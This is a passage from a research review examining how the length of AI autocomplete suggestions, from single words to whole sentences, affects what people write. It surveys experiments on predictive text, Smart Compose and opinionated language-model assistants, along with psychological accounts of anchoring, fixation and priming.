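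When the preview was showing, people writing reviews tapped from one accepted suggestion to the next in less than 0.3 seconds 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% of the time when it was hidden. In later slides, *Predictive Text Biases Writers*, Arnold (2021) comments that people tapping that fast probably didn't look, and had decided on the phrase, or several words of it, before they started tapping. When students took words from a button, they took all six words of the phrase 14% of the time.

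The preview lets a student decide once instead of at each word, and she may accept words that she would have rejected individually.

None of this made the students faster. With the preview, they inserted words from the same button more quickly (0.8 seconds per word instead of 1.1), but they paused for longer before accepting a suggestion (1.2 seconds instead of 0.9). The 2016 paper reports a significant difference in the average pause after a suggestion, yet it gives 1.3 seconds for both keyboards. Arnold's dissertation gives 1.8 seconds with the preview and 1.3 without it, which fits the reported difference better. In the dissertation, students also took longer to switch from one button to another with the preview (2.2 seconds instead of 1.4), presumably because they were reading.

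The students' own ratings fit the idea that phrases did more than save typing. Students rated the phrase keyboard 0.7 points higher than the single-word keyboard both for helping them think of how to say something ($p = .02$) and for helping them think of what to say ($p = .07$). The second estimate is noisier and falls just short of the usual significance threshold, but the increases were the same size, so these results are not evidence that phrases helped with wording and not with ideas. In the final survey, students also reported that the phrases gave them ideas more often than the single words did ($p = .03$).

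Eleven participants preferred the single-word suggestions and nine preferred the phrases. Some felt the phrases pushed them into less creative ways of thinking, while the single words let them write in their "own words". Others said a suggested phrase was better than what they'd had in mind. Independent raters found no significant difference in quality between the two sets of reviews.

### How much the comparison can support

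The experiment isolates the length of the displayed text, but it is small. The main results come from 61 of the 80 reviews and 16 of the 20 students, because the researchers excluded reviews in which more than 95% of the words came from suggestions.

The exclusion can't have removed many more phrase reviews than others, so it can't have distorted the comparison much. Of the 19 excluded reviews, 16 came from the four students who were dropped from the analysis entirely, and they wrote half of those with the preview and half without. The setting was odd, though, because one student in five wrote four whole reviews almost entirely by tapping suggestions, which few people would do if they wanted to tell their friends about a restaurant.

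The preview was also new to the students, whereas they probably knew single-word suggestions from their phones. Arnold warns in his dissertation that the students may have overused the phrases to see how they worked or to please the experimenter, and that the measured effects are therefore probably too large. Baumler and Daumé raise a related concern about paid online workers, who have less reason than ordinary writers to check that a long suggestion matches what they mean. Experiments with these workers may therefore overstate the influence of phrases and paragraphs.

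The chapter on suggestion length in Arnold's dissertation describes the same experiment, with the same 20 students and the same reviews, but adds fuller timing figures and a warning about effect sizes. His conclusion that phrases make writing more predictable than single words therefore rests on one set of data. In the dissertation's only other direct comparison, raters judged the sentiment of 500 suggestions of each kind, but nobody wrote anything with those suggestions.

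The 2016 experiment also had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how far either keyboard moved people from what they would have written unaided. Its suggestions were at most six words long. A phrase such as "it is a great place to" commits the writer to an opinion but leaves her to finish the sentence. A sentence completion would finish it for her, which might increase the effect or make her more likely to reject the whole suggestion, and we can't determine which from this experiment.

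The simple language model is another limitation, because a current model could change the result in either direction. Its phrases would more often match what the writer was about to type, but those that didn't match would fit the context better, so people might accept more of them. Arnold and colleagues expected suggestions to have more influence as the technology improved.

The largest unanswered question is whether suggestions change what writers mean or only how they word it. In his 2021 slides, Arnold raises the possibility that the writer had already chosen what to say and accepted a different wording for convenience. Bhat and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research on suggestions for often leaving it unclear whether an effect was on language or on ideas. They propose measuring influence on ideas by comparing the topics in the suggestions with the writer's own topics, and measuring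 influence on language by looking at features such as sentence structure.

Arnold and colleagues report no such analysis of the 2016 reviews. The students' comments suggest that some ideas came from the phrases, but people can be wrong about where their ideas came from. The 2018 experiment with slanted phrases shows a change in the opinions people expressed, but it had no one-word condition. So the evidence that longer suggestions have a larger effect is clearest for wording, weaker for topics, and missing for stance and attitudes after writing.

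### An experiment that found no effect

A study of a commercial tool that offers longer suggestions also had a null result. In *The Unexpected Effects of Google Smart Compose on Open-Ended Writing Tasks*, Cummings, Le and colleagues asked people at an American university to write for 25 minutes on whether luck or hard work matters more for success. They turned Smart Compose on in Google Docs for 55 participants and off for 59.

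The two groups wrote almost the same amount, averaging 586 words with Smart Compose and 596 without. Sentences averaged 21 words in both groups. Cummings and colleagues found no significant differences in vocabulary, sentence structure, cohesion or reading difficulty. They suggest that the caption experiment may have found an effect because its participants wrote single sentences on phones, whereas theirs developed an argument on a laptop.

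That may be right, but the two results don't conflict. Constant suggestions shortened the captions by about 0.8 words. In the essay experiment, sentence length varied so much between writers that the true difference between the groups could plausibly be nearly two words in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on captions.

The participants also had little time to absorb anything from the suggestions. On average they saw 68, accepted 32 as offered, edited 14 and rejected 22. They spent about 12 seconds on them in total, or less than a fifth of a second on each. At that speed, they were probably accepting the ends of words and phrases they were already typing. The experiment is some evidence that a cautious tool can offer dozens of suggestions without visibly changing an essay's structure.

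Cummings explains in the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study Implications of Google Smart Compose* (2024) that the team wanted to know whether Smart Compose affected writers' content. The essay question asked for an opinion, so it would have suited a test of stance. But the published measures cover length and style, not what the essays argued, and nobody reports whether the tool led more people to credit luck.

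### Later experiments with newer models

No published experiment appears to have varied only the length of suggestions, from a word to a phrase to a sentence, with a modern language model. The closest experiments either vary something else as well or don't test single-word suggestions.

*Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) compared two interfaces in a study of 18 people writing on mobile devices. One interface added text word by word, and the other offered a list of phrases. The choice of interface affected the length of the text, its wording and how far people felt they were its authors. But unlike a suggestion bar, the word-by-word interface had the AI keep writing while the user steered it, whereas with the list the user chose each phrase. Any difference could therefore come from who had the initiative rather than from the length of the suggestions.

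In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six phrase suggestions at a time from GPT-2, an early large language model. Unlike the 2016 experiment, this one included writing without suggestions. Showing several phrases helped people come up with ideas but made them less efficient. This supports the view that phrases can contribute ideas, but every suggestion was a phrase, so the results don't show how single words from the same model would have affected writers.

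*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) compared suggested sentences with whole suggested messages, and Dhillon et al. (2024) compared suggested sentences with suggested paragraphs. Neither experiment had a one-word condition.

Many recent experiments keep suggestion length fixed because they study other questions. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to keep every inline suggestion to ten words or fewer. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) studied how to preserve writers' sense of authorship and recommended limiting suggestion length. But their experiment, with 176 people, offered only sentence-level suggestions, so it could not test whether shorter ones would have helped.

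## What happens in the writer's mind when a sentence appears

Comparing finished texts can show that suggestions changed them, but not how. To find out, a few researchers have watched people write with suggestions and asked them what they were thinking.

Bhat and colleagues developed their extension of Hayes's model of writing from a study of this kind. They asked 14 students and recent graduates in India to watch and review two little-known films. Each participant reviewed the first film unaided and the second with inline phrase suggestions, which appeared after a 0.3-second pause. Pressing Tab inserted one word at a time. The participants talked to themselves as they wrote, then watched a recording of the session and explained what they had been doing.

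The suggestions came from GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on either positive or negative film reviews. The participants had already rated their films, so the researchers knew how much each writer's opinion differed from the slant of the suggestions.

### From the screen to the sentence

One participant, who had liked the film, typed "The protagonists", and the system suggested "were different from each other". The participant agreed but wanted to name the characters first, so they typed the two names, then wrote that the men were very different "not just in skin colour but in every realm of life" and explained why. The participant said later that without the suggestion they would probably have given a general description of the characters.

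This suggestion supplied the main point of the sentence, even though the participant typed past it when it appeared. Counting accepted words would therefore probably miss its influence. In Hayes's terms, the suggestion contributed to the proposer, the process that comes up with ideas.

Other suggestions affected only the wording. One participant who had written "warm and funny" saw "heartwarming", preferred it, and changed the phrase to "funny and heartwarming". Another participant saw "great acting, good storyline and a great cast" and borrowed only its pattern, writing "great acting, effective cinematography, beautiful music". Some suggestions only saved typing, as when the system completed "per" to "perception".

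Bhat and colleagues saw writers replace their own wording with the system's, but not abandon an idea they had already formed. Suggestions either added to a writer's existing ideas or supplied one when the writer had none. This supports the premise that a long suggestion steers writers mainly when it arrives before they have settled on a claim.

Half-formed ideas were easier to lose. One participant described losing a thought when an unrelated suggestion appeared. Bhat, Agashe and Joshi had found the same problem in a pilot with six writers, who often forgot what they had planned to write after reading an irrelevant suggestion (*How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?*, 2021). A suggestion can therefore keep a writer's own idea out of the text even if she doesn't adopt the suggestion.

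Writers also responded to suggestions differently depending on how much they had worked out what they wanted to say. One film reviewer who already had a point in mind avoided the suggestions so as not to be influenced. Another was stuck after the first sentence and went along with a suggestion because they "didn't have anything else in mind".

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 people to use GPT-4 either from the start or only after writing down at least three ideas of their own. GPT-4 was a separate idea generator and didn't suggest text inline. People who used it from the start produced fewer ideas, and their ideas were closer to the model's. The design guarantees some of this difference, because the second group had to come up with three ideas before seeing any from GPT-4. But they could have replaced those ideas afterwards, and they seem to have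 kept at least some.

In the 2021 pilot, six writers used an editor that completed half-typed words and, after a longer pause, suggested phrases. Some writers accepted a whole phrase to see where it led, deleted it, and then wrote their own sentence from the idea. They used word completions to help with spelling, for example by accepting "interesting" and deleting "ing" to get "interest". The writers found irrelevant suggestions most annoying when they were long, because they had wasted effort reading them. Together, the six accepted 163 phrase completions and 50 word completions, but the pilot doesn't report how many of each they saw.

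The film reviewers wrote shorter, plainer sentences with suggestions than without. One participant's unaided review had several sentences on how the actors understood their characters, while the aided one said "The acting was flat and the writing was terrible." Two participants called the acting in different films "top-notch." However, everyone wrote the unaided review first and about a different film, so tiredness or the films themselves may explain part of the difference.

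### When the suggestion disagrees with the writer

Film reviewers usually noticed and got annoyed when the system suggested opinions opposite to their own. One who had given a film nine out of ten told the screen, "No, it is not a bad movie!" Most of these reviewers dismissed the suggested opinions.

Suggestions seem to have been more persuasive when they differed less from the writer's own opinion. One participant, who had rated a film eight, complained about its slow pacing. After reading the system's positive suggestions, the participant decided they were "being too much of a downer" and wrote the rest of the review more warmly. Another participant, who had given a film five, began with faint praise and grew more critical as negative suggestions kept coming. This writer believed that the suggestions reflected what people on the internet thought of the film. A third believed this too but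 toned the criticism down, feeling unqualified to be so harsh.

Only a few people fell into each of these groups, and the researchers' ranges for agreement and slight disagreement overlap. Mild disagreement could plausibly persuade more than strong disagreement, but a study of 14 people is too small to establish that.

Writers could reject a suggested opinion and still take up its subject. After one participant criticised the acting, the system suggested "but the writing is also pretty good". The participant disagreed and wrote that "the writing of the film was weird", and later said that seeing the word "writing" had prompted the sentence. Another participant accepted the suggestion "made it all the more interesting" but changed "interesting" to "tiresome".

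The participant who found the writing weird had started the review by calling the film "okay-ish". When the system suggested "this movie is very good", they exclaimed that it wasn't, and wrote "this movie is not good". So the suggestions led this writer towards the suggested topics but away from the suggested stance. In an experiment that measured only writers' average stance, reactions like this would partly cancel out cases where a suggestion persuaded someone.

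A writer can take ideas and phrases from a slanted system and still say roughly what she thinks of a film. In the pilot, other people read the six reviews written with suggestions and guessed the writers' star ratings. Their average guess for each review was within one point of the real rating, and the guesses did not lean consistently towards the slant of the suggestions. Six reviews are too few, however, to rule out a modest shift.

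### Reading when one would have been thinking

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about social media's effect on society using an assistant based on GPT-3. The researchers randomly chose whether each person's assistant would praise or criticise social media. Suggestions appeared at the cursor after a pause of about two seconds.

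Right after the writing task, an interviewer replayed the session on screen, pausing whenever something notable happened, such as a suggestion appearing or the participant accepting one, to ask what the participant had been thinking. The researchers also analysed 1,291 logged sessions from the 2023 experiment with a similar assistant. People wrote with the assistant in 829 of these sessions and unaided in 462.

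Bhat and colleagues divide their findings into three stages. The first is *attention capture*, in which a suggestion draws writers away from their own thinking. One participant, who had stopped to compose a sentence, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another said the assistant needed one second for a sentence that would have taken them much longer. One trained writer started typing faster to keep the assistant from interrupting.

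The timing makes such interruptions likely, because a pause for thought is also the software's cue to suggest something.

The second stage is *agreement-governed inclusion*. The writer asks whether she agrees with the sentence on the screen instead of asking herself what she thinks about the subject. Participants' standard for agreement was low. One kept two sentences because they didn't contradict the argument. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment, because they "weren't wrong".

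A writer can reject every suggestion she thinks is false and still end up writing about a subject that came from the assistant, because people agree with far more statements than they would choose to write. The resident writing about her high street may have planned to mention children's safety. If the assistant suggests that closing the road would clean up the air, she may agree and write about that as well.

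Some participants also took good prose as a sign of expertise. Two of them said that after reading several suggestions in full, they came to trust the assistant and began pressing Tab before reading the whole sentence. Three others found the assistant intrusive throughout. One disagreed with its opinions, one thought its suggestions were unoriginal, and the trained writer said it kept taking the text in the wrong direction.

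In the third stage, *post-hoc personalization*, writers adapt the text they have accepted. One participant deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The same participant accepted a suggested sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then looked for a reason to agree with it and added a personal experience.

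Some participants drew ideas even from sentences they rejected. One critic of social media, whose assistant kept suggesting sentences in its favor, said a suggestion made them want to argue against the point. Another disagreed with a suggestion and wrote about the same topic from the opposite side.

In what Bhat and colleagues call *reactive writing*, the writer judges suggested text and then elaborates on it, instead of first coming up with her own ideas. Most participants felt in control throughout because they could edit or delete anything.

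An assistant can suggest an idea without writing text for the draft. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) studied assistants that comment on a draft and write text for it only when the writer asks. Writers asked for text in 22% of the 1,100 interventions and accepted 84% of what they got. Several warned that being able to request text for every comment could narrow their thinking too early. Comments can still direct a writer's attention, but she has to turn the idea into a sentence herself. An inline sentence completion supplies both the idea and the sentence, and she can accept them with a few key presses.

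The interviews can't show how common each reaction is. People are also sometimes wrong about what led them to an idea, even while watching a replay. Some questions in the interview guide may have encouraged participants to credit the suggestions, such as what a suggestion made them think and what they had been planning to write instead of one they accepted. The logs from the larger experiment provide a check that doesn't depend on memory.

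### Where the time went

In the logged sessions, people writing with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in 248 to 250 seconds on average compared with 269 for people writing unaided. About one in four participants with the assistant accepted nothing, and one in ten took more than three quarters of their post from it. The median participant with the assistant accepted 28 words of a 112-word post and finished in 213 seconds, about 10% sooner than the median unaided writer, who took 237 seconds.

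Accepted text saves typing, which takes up only part of a session, so there is no reason to expect the two percentages to match. At 40 words a minute, those 28 words would take 42 seconds to type. The median saving was 24 seconds, which leaves about 18 seconds unaccounted for, or more if the suggestions also saved people some thinking.

Reading probably explains much of it. Participants had a suggestion on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds, more than 40% of the session. Bhat and colleagues estimated from the unaided writers' pauses that suggestions would have been visible to those writers for 72 seconds. They conclude that participants spent at least the difference, roughly 40 seconds, evaluating suggestions.

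That minimum may be a little high. The assistant in the 2023 experiment revealed its text letter by letter, and participants accepted it word by word, so they presumably spent some of those seconds waiting and pressing Tab. By comparison, Cummings and colleagues' participants, who wrote essays with Smart Compose, spent about 12 seconds on suggestions in 25 minutes of writing. The two tools differed in timing and content as well as in length, but participants in the 2023 experiment had far more opportunity to absorb an idea.

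### Topics in the suggestions and in the posts

Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying, privacy and global connections, to see whether ideas from the suggestions ended up in the posts. A language model proposed topics for a sample of the text, software grouped them, and two researchers merged and split the groups by hand. A newer model then labelled each piece of text. The team left out general statements such as "social media is good for society", which belong to no particular topic.

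They compared each topic's share of the suggestions with its share of the posts, separately for the positive and the critical assistant, which gave 40 pairs of figures. With the critical assistant, for example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the posts. Across the 40 pairs, a topic's share of the suggestions explained 85% of the variation in its share of the posts ($R^2 = 0.85$). On average, when a topic's share of the suggestions was ten percentage points higher, its share of the posts was 6.4 points higher.

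The match was weaker but still clear in the words participants typed themselves ($R^2$ = 0.51), where ten more points in the suggestions went with 2.4 more in the text.

The $R^2$ of 0.85 was computed from averages over about 400 people each, which smooth out most of the differences between individuals. It doesn't mean that the suggestions determined 85% of what anyone wrote. People and language models also tend to write about some of the same topics. Many posts about social media would mention addiction even without a suggestion.

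The researchers then looked at individual writers. If a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that her post covered it were 3.97 times as high as if she had seen none. Counting only the text she had typed herself, they were 1.65 times as high. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 10% of writers cover a topic without seeing a suggestion on it, 3.97 times the odds is about 31%, and 1.65 times the odds is about 15%.

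### Who chose the topic

These odds don't show how much the suggestions steer writers, because writers also influence the suggestions. A language model continues the text before the cursor. If someone types "My teenagers can't put their phones down" and pauses, the next suggestion will probably be about addiction. The topic then appears in both the suggestion and the post, even though the writer raised it first.

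The analysis uses totals for each session, so it doesn't separate what people wrote before a suggestion from what they wrote after it. This is a particular problem for the 1.65 figure, because the text people type themselves also prompts the suggestions. The researchers also found that each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about it, including 1.95 that the writer typed. But people who write longer posts also have more pauses in which to see suggestions, which would produce some of that relationship even without steering.

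*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* shows how strongly a writer's text can affect the assistant. The researchers first instructed the model to favour one side, but it switched to the writer's side if she argued strongly for it, so they had to insert a second instruction just before her latest sentence. Even then, judges found that 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of its endings for sentences the participant had begun. The writer probably influenced the topics of the suggestions at least as strongly as their stance, since the instructions specified a side but no topics.

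The 2023 experiment avoided this problem by assigning assistants at random, so on average the groups should have started with the same interests. Participants with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the unaided group did, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections. The assistants must have caused these differences. But the finished posts include suggestions that participants accepted, so the comparison doesn't show whether the assistants also changed what people wrote in their own words.

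*AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (Poddar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether suggestions change the topics people write about. The researchers asked people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality platform, with an assistant that suggested ways to complete their sentences. They had trained one version of GPT-2 to favour hobbies, one hospitality and one work, and randomly assigned one to each person. The table shows the average number of words that the 192 people in the analysis wrote on each topic.

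| Topic of the text | Assistant favouring hobbies | Assistant favouring hospitality | Assistant favouring work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests and hobbies | 19.6 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 40.7 | 28.8 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 |

People whose assistant favoured a topic wrote more about it than the other groups did. The differences are large for hobbies and work but smaller for hospitality, probably because the task already called for writing about hospitality and everyone wrote a lot about it. Two researchers sorted the sentences by topic knowing which assistant each person had used. This could have influenced borderline cases, but it is unlikely to have doubled the word counts.

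Poddar and colleagues then adjusted for the number of words each person had accepted. The effect remained, and they conclude that suggestions influenced people who only read them. This conclusion is less secure than the main result, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random but the participants decided how much to accept. People who accept nothing from an assistant that talks about hobbies may differ from people who accept nothing from one that talks about work, so comparing the two groups is no longer a randomised test.

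The best evidence that suggestions don't change the text writers produce themselves comes from *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023). Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 essays on questions such as what students should learn at school. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When working with a model, they could press Tab to see five possible continuations.

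The writers accepted suggestions about 70% of the time, and a model wrote roughly a third of the characters in the essays written with one. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than the others and made fewer distinct points, but the repetition came from the model's text. The phrases writers typed themselves were as varied with a model as without one, and the points they made themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. Padmakumar and He conclude that the suggestions did not affect the writers' own choice of words or arguments.

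Their measure doesn't support so broad a conclusion. They tested whether writers became more like one another, but suggestions can change what people write without making them more alike. If one writer takes up a suggested point about cooking lessons and another takes up one about history, both have followed a suggestion, yet their essays are as different as before. The effect should be easier to detect when an assistant pushes everyone towards the same few topics. In this study, the two models' settings encouraged varied suggestions, and nobody had told either model to take a side.

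The interface was also less intrusive. Writers had to request at least five sets of suggestions per essay, but they chose when, so no suggested sentence interrupted a thought they were still forming. If capturing attention is an important part of how suggestions steer writers, the steering should be weaker in an editor like this one. The results fit that prediction, but the experiment can't separate the effect of requesting suggestions from the effect of using a model that doesn't favour one side.

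### What a word-prediction group would add

*Reactive Writers* describes how sentence completions can steer a writer, but it does not test whether they do so more than word predictions, because nobody in the study used them. The interviewees all saw sentence suggestions, and the comparison group in the logs saw no suggestions.

Bhat and colleagues chose an opinionated assistant because its influence would be easier to see. They expect more neutral tools to capture attention too, but say the effects on opinion may depend on the assistant taking a side. An assistant with no instructions would probably follow the writer's own direction more often.

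The models in these studies are also old. Participants in the film study rejected factually wrong suggestions, such as one that mentioned special effects in a film that had none. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, so writers would have fewer reasons to reject its suggestions, but more of those suggestions would also match what the writers already meant.

An experiment could test the effect of suggestion length by showing some people only the next word from the same opinionated model, at the same pauses. If the reactions reported in the interviews depend on having a claim to agree with or argue against, they should be much rarer in that group.

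## Whether anchoring, priming and fixation explain the effect

The usual explanation for why suggestions influence writers is anchoring, in which a person's judgment shifts towards a value or idea they have just encountered. Bhat and colleagues write that suggestions "anchored" their participants' thoughts around particular framings, and they also mention priming and default effects. Whether the length of a suggestion matters depends on which process is involved, because some need a whole sentence and others work with a single word.

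### What the anchoring experiments found

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, or a similar quantity. The researchers first spun a wheel of fortune and asked whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. For the African question, people who got 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and people who got 65 gave a median of 45. The estimates differed by about a third as much as the anchors did:

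$$\frac{45-25}{65-10}\approx 0.36$$

This figure would be 0 if people had ignored the wheel and 1 if they had repeated its number. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Anchoring replicates very well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put four estimation questions to 6,344 people in 36 samples and found the effect in every sample on every question. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which stays large after corrections for publication bias. But the effect is smaller, or absent, when people merely come across the anchor without comparing it with anything, or when the anchor is a random number, so the famous wheel-of-fortune example is not typical.

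*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a courtroom experiment that is closer to using a writing assistant, because the anchor was a proposal. Judges considered a prosecutor's demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. Those who considered the higher one gave sentences almost eight months longer, again about a third of the gap between the two demands, although they knew that a computer science student had made the demand.

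### Two accounts of why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon. Students given five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median of 2,250, while those who saw the numbers in ascending order gave 512. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from there, but by far too little, since the answer is 40,320. A writer might similarly accept a suggested sentence and edit it only until it seems good enough.

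*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) proposes selective recall instead. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, people imagine that it is and think of facts that fit, such as the distance from the north of the United States to the south. Those facts are still fresh in their minds when they make their own estimate.

Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students about the size of a landmark. Some first said whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, or than 25 metres, and then estimated its height or width. The high and low anchors produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions were about the same dimension, but 0.24 apart when the dimensions differed. If the number alone were responsible, the gap should have been about the same in both cases.

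Anchoring best supports the case against long suggestions if it works through selective recall. If the resident writing about her high street considers whether closing it "would drive customers away from the shops", she may remember shops that shut after roadworks. If the system suggested only the word "drive", she would have no claim to check against her memory.

Neither account has done well in recent tests. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four preregistered studies with 898 people. The first study is weaker evidence than the other three because it limited the total time, not the time for each question. People with a two-minute limit finished in less than half the time of the others, but most of them answered only 12 to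 17 of the 30 questions, so they probably spent about as long on each one. The other three studies limited the time for each question, but anchoring was clear in only one of them and weak or absent in the other two.

Experiments have also cast doubt on selective recall. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce one of the theory's main findings. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* used a task closer to coming up with ideas, in which people compared an item with an anchor and then named an example from the item's category. The anchor did not bring matching examples to mind. The dispute continues, and a conference paper, *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, defends both accounts.

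Anchoring is a reliable effect, but researchers don't agree on what causes it. Calling a suggestion's influence "anchoring" likens it to what happens with numbers but doesn't explain how the influence works.

### How far a sentence resembles a number

An estimate of 45 is closer to an anchor of 65 than an estimate of 25 is, but sentences have no such scale. If two reasons for closing a road are that it "would clean up the air" and "would make the walk to school safer", neither is nearer to a third reason. Stance comes closest to a scale, because people can rate how much a text supports the plan. Röseler and colleagues mention one experiment that used words instead of numbers as anchors, in which people judged the feelings of characters in stories. But in their own studies, anchoring weakened or vanished when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options instead of giving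 a number. Because anchoring may not survive a change of answer format, it is a weak basis for predicting its effect on prose.

Text suggestions resemble anchors more closely in the comparison step. Anchoring is strongest when people have to compare the anchor with what they are judging, and the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed did something similar when they considered whether they agreed with a suggestion. Arnold and colleagues concluded from their 2016 experiment that people treated phrases as suggestions of what to say, and single words as predictions of what they would type. To check a prediction, a writer only has to decide whether it's the word she was about to type.

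Anchoring can predict a larger effect for sentences, but the suggestion must take a position and the writer must consider it, whatever its length. For example, suggesting "worst" to a restaurant reviewer who has typed "The" should anchor her more than suggesting a twelve-word sentence about parking.

Anchoring should also be weaker for people who already know what they think. Strack and Mussweiler expect no effect on someone who knows the answer. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) also predict that the comparison with the anchor should add nothing if the question itself already brings the same information to mind. By analogy, a resident who has listed her reasons for and against the closure should be harder to anchor than one who has just opened a blank page.

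Strack and Mussweiler's account also allows for contrast, in which a judgment moves away from the anchor. They found contrast when the two questions were about things that were different enough. The film reviewer who saw "this movie is very good" and wrote that it was not good could count as an example. If movement in either direction fits the theory, writing data will rarely contradict it.

### Fixation on an example

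Design fixation is closer to writing, because people produce something of their own after seeing an example. In 1991 the engineer David Jansson and the psychologist Steven Smith gave designers problems such as inventing a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. Designers who were also shown a flawed example produced about as many designs as the others, but their designs shared more features with the example, including its flaws. The instructions for the cup ruled out straws, but the example had one, and people who had seen it were more likely to draw cups with straws.

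Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg found fixation again in 2005 among students with no design training. The effect was much weaker when they told the students to avoid the example's faults. So fixation can persist despite a general rule against a feature, but a specific warning reduces it.

None of this research compares suggesting a word with suggesting a sentence. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on an AI sketching tool, cites findings that detailed images cause more fixation than rough sketches. A full sentence might similarly cause more fixation than a single word, though length is not the same as detail. According to the paper, experiments on whether generative AI increases fixation have also produced contradictory results.

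Two recent experiments come closer to AI-assisted writing. Qin and colleagues compared people who used GPT-4 from the start with people who first wrote down three ideas, and presented the study as a test of fixation. Participants had to support a health claim, such as the claim that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. The ready-made prompts asked GPT-4 for four ideas of up to 50 words each, so the suggestions were long.

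The study measured similarity to GPT-4's ideas by overlap in vocabulary, which can't distinguish a borrowed idea from borrowed wording. Its statistical analysis attributes the benefit of thinking first to a stronger sense of autonomy and ownership, which would make the benefit more a matter of motivation than of memory. But participants rated their autonomy and ownership after the task, and some may have felt more ownership because they had come up with more ideas.

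Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks about it. The AI's help was a full answer for the analytical task and an outline with key points for the creative one. Welzel and Vincent compared every response with the same AI text, including responses by people who had never seen it, to tell how much similarity would have arisen anyway.

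People who saw the AI text wrote responses closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment, but not significantly closer in meaning. The effect was stronger for the full answer than for the outline. This difference seems to come from length or completeness, but the tasks also differed, and people may copy more when they analyse a story than when they invent something.

Neither experiment demonstrates fixation in Jansson and Smith's sense. The designers in Jansson and Smith's study reproduced a feature that the instructions ruled out, but a participant who uses an AI's idea may just have decided that it was good.

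### When some ideas block others

A suggestion might also keep a writer from thinking of other ideas. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka had people memorise lists of words and then gave some participants part of the list as a reminder. They recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who got no reminder. Psychologists call this part-list cueing and have reproduced it many times. The loss tends to grow with the number of words shown.

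One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees described something like it after reading critical suggestions about social media: "I started thinking less about the pros." The researchers also mapped the sentences from the larger experiment by meaning and found that those written with an assistant covered a narrower area than those written without one. But an assistant that argues for one side would narrow the texts even if it didn't affect anyone's memory, because participants took part of their text directly from it.

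If part-list cueing does occur in writing, a suggestion's length matters only because a longer suggestion can contain more ideas. The reminders in the memory experiments were single words, so the word "addiction" alone could presumably keep a writer from thinking of "friendship". A twelve-word sentence about addiction would then crowd out no more ideas than the single word, though a long suggestion that lists addiction, bullying and loneliness would crowd out more.

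Writers also have no fixed list to recall. They can construct a new argument, and someone else's idea may remind them of one. Research on brainstorming is mixed. Qin and colleagues cite one study in which seeing other people's ideas made participants' own ideas less diverse, and another in which early or repeated examples made people more creative. A direct test would be to have writers list every argument they can think of after they finish writing, then count the ones the assistant never mentioned.

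### Sentence structure and other kinds of priming

In priming, something a person has just seen or said makes related responses more likely. The psycholinguist Kathryn Bock showed in 1986 that sentence structure can be primed. People repeated a sentence and then described an unrelated picture. After saying that a rock star sold an undercover agent some cocaine, they were more likely to say that a girl was handing a man a paintbrush. After saying that the rock star sold some cocaine to an undercover agent, they were more likely to say that the girl was handing a paintbrush to a man.

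The two versions mean the same thing, and drug deals are unrelated to paintbrushes, so only the sentence structure carried over. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues confirmed in a 2016 meta-analysis that the effect is robust and that it is larger when the two sentences share a verb.

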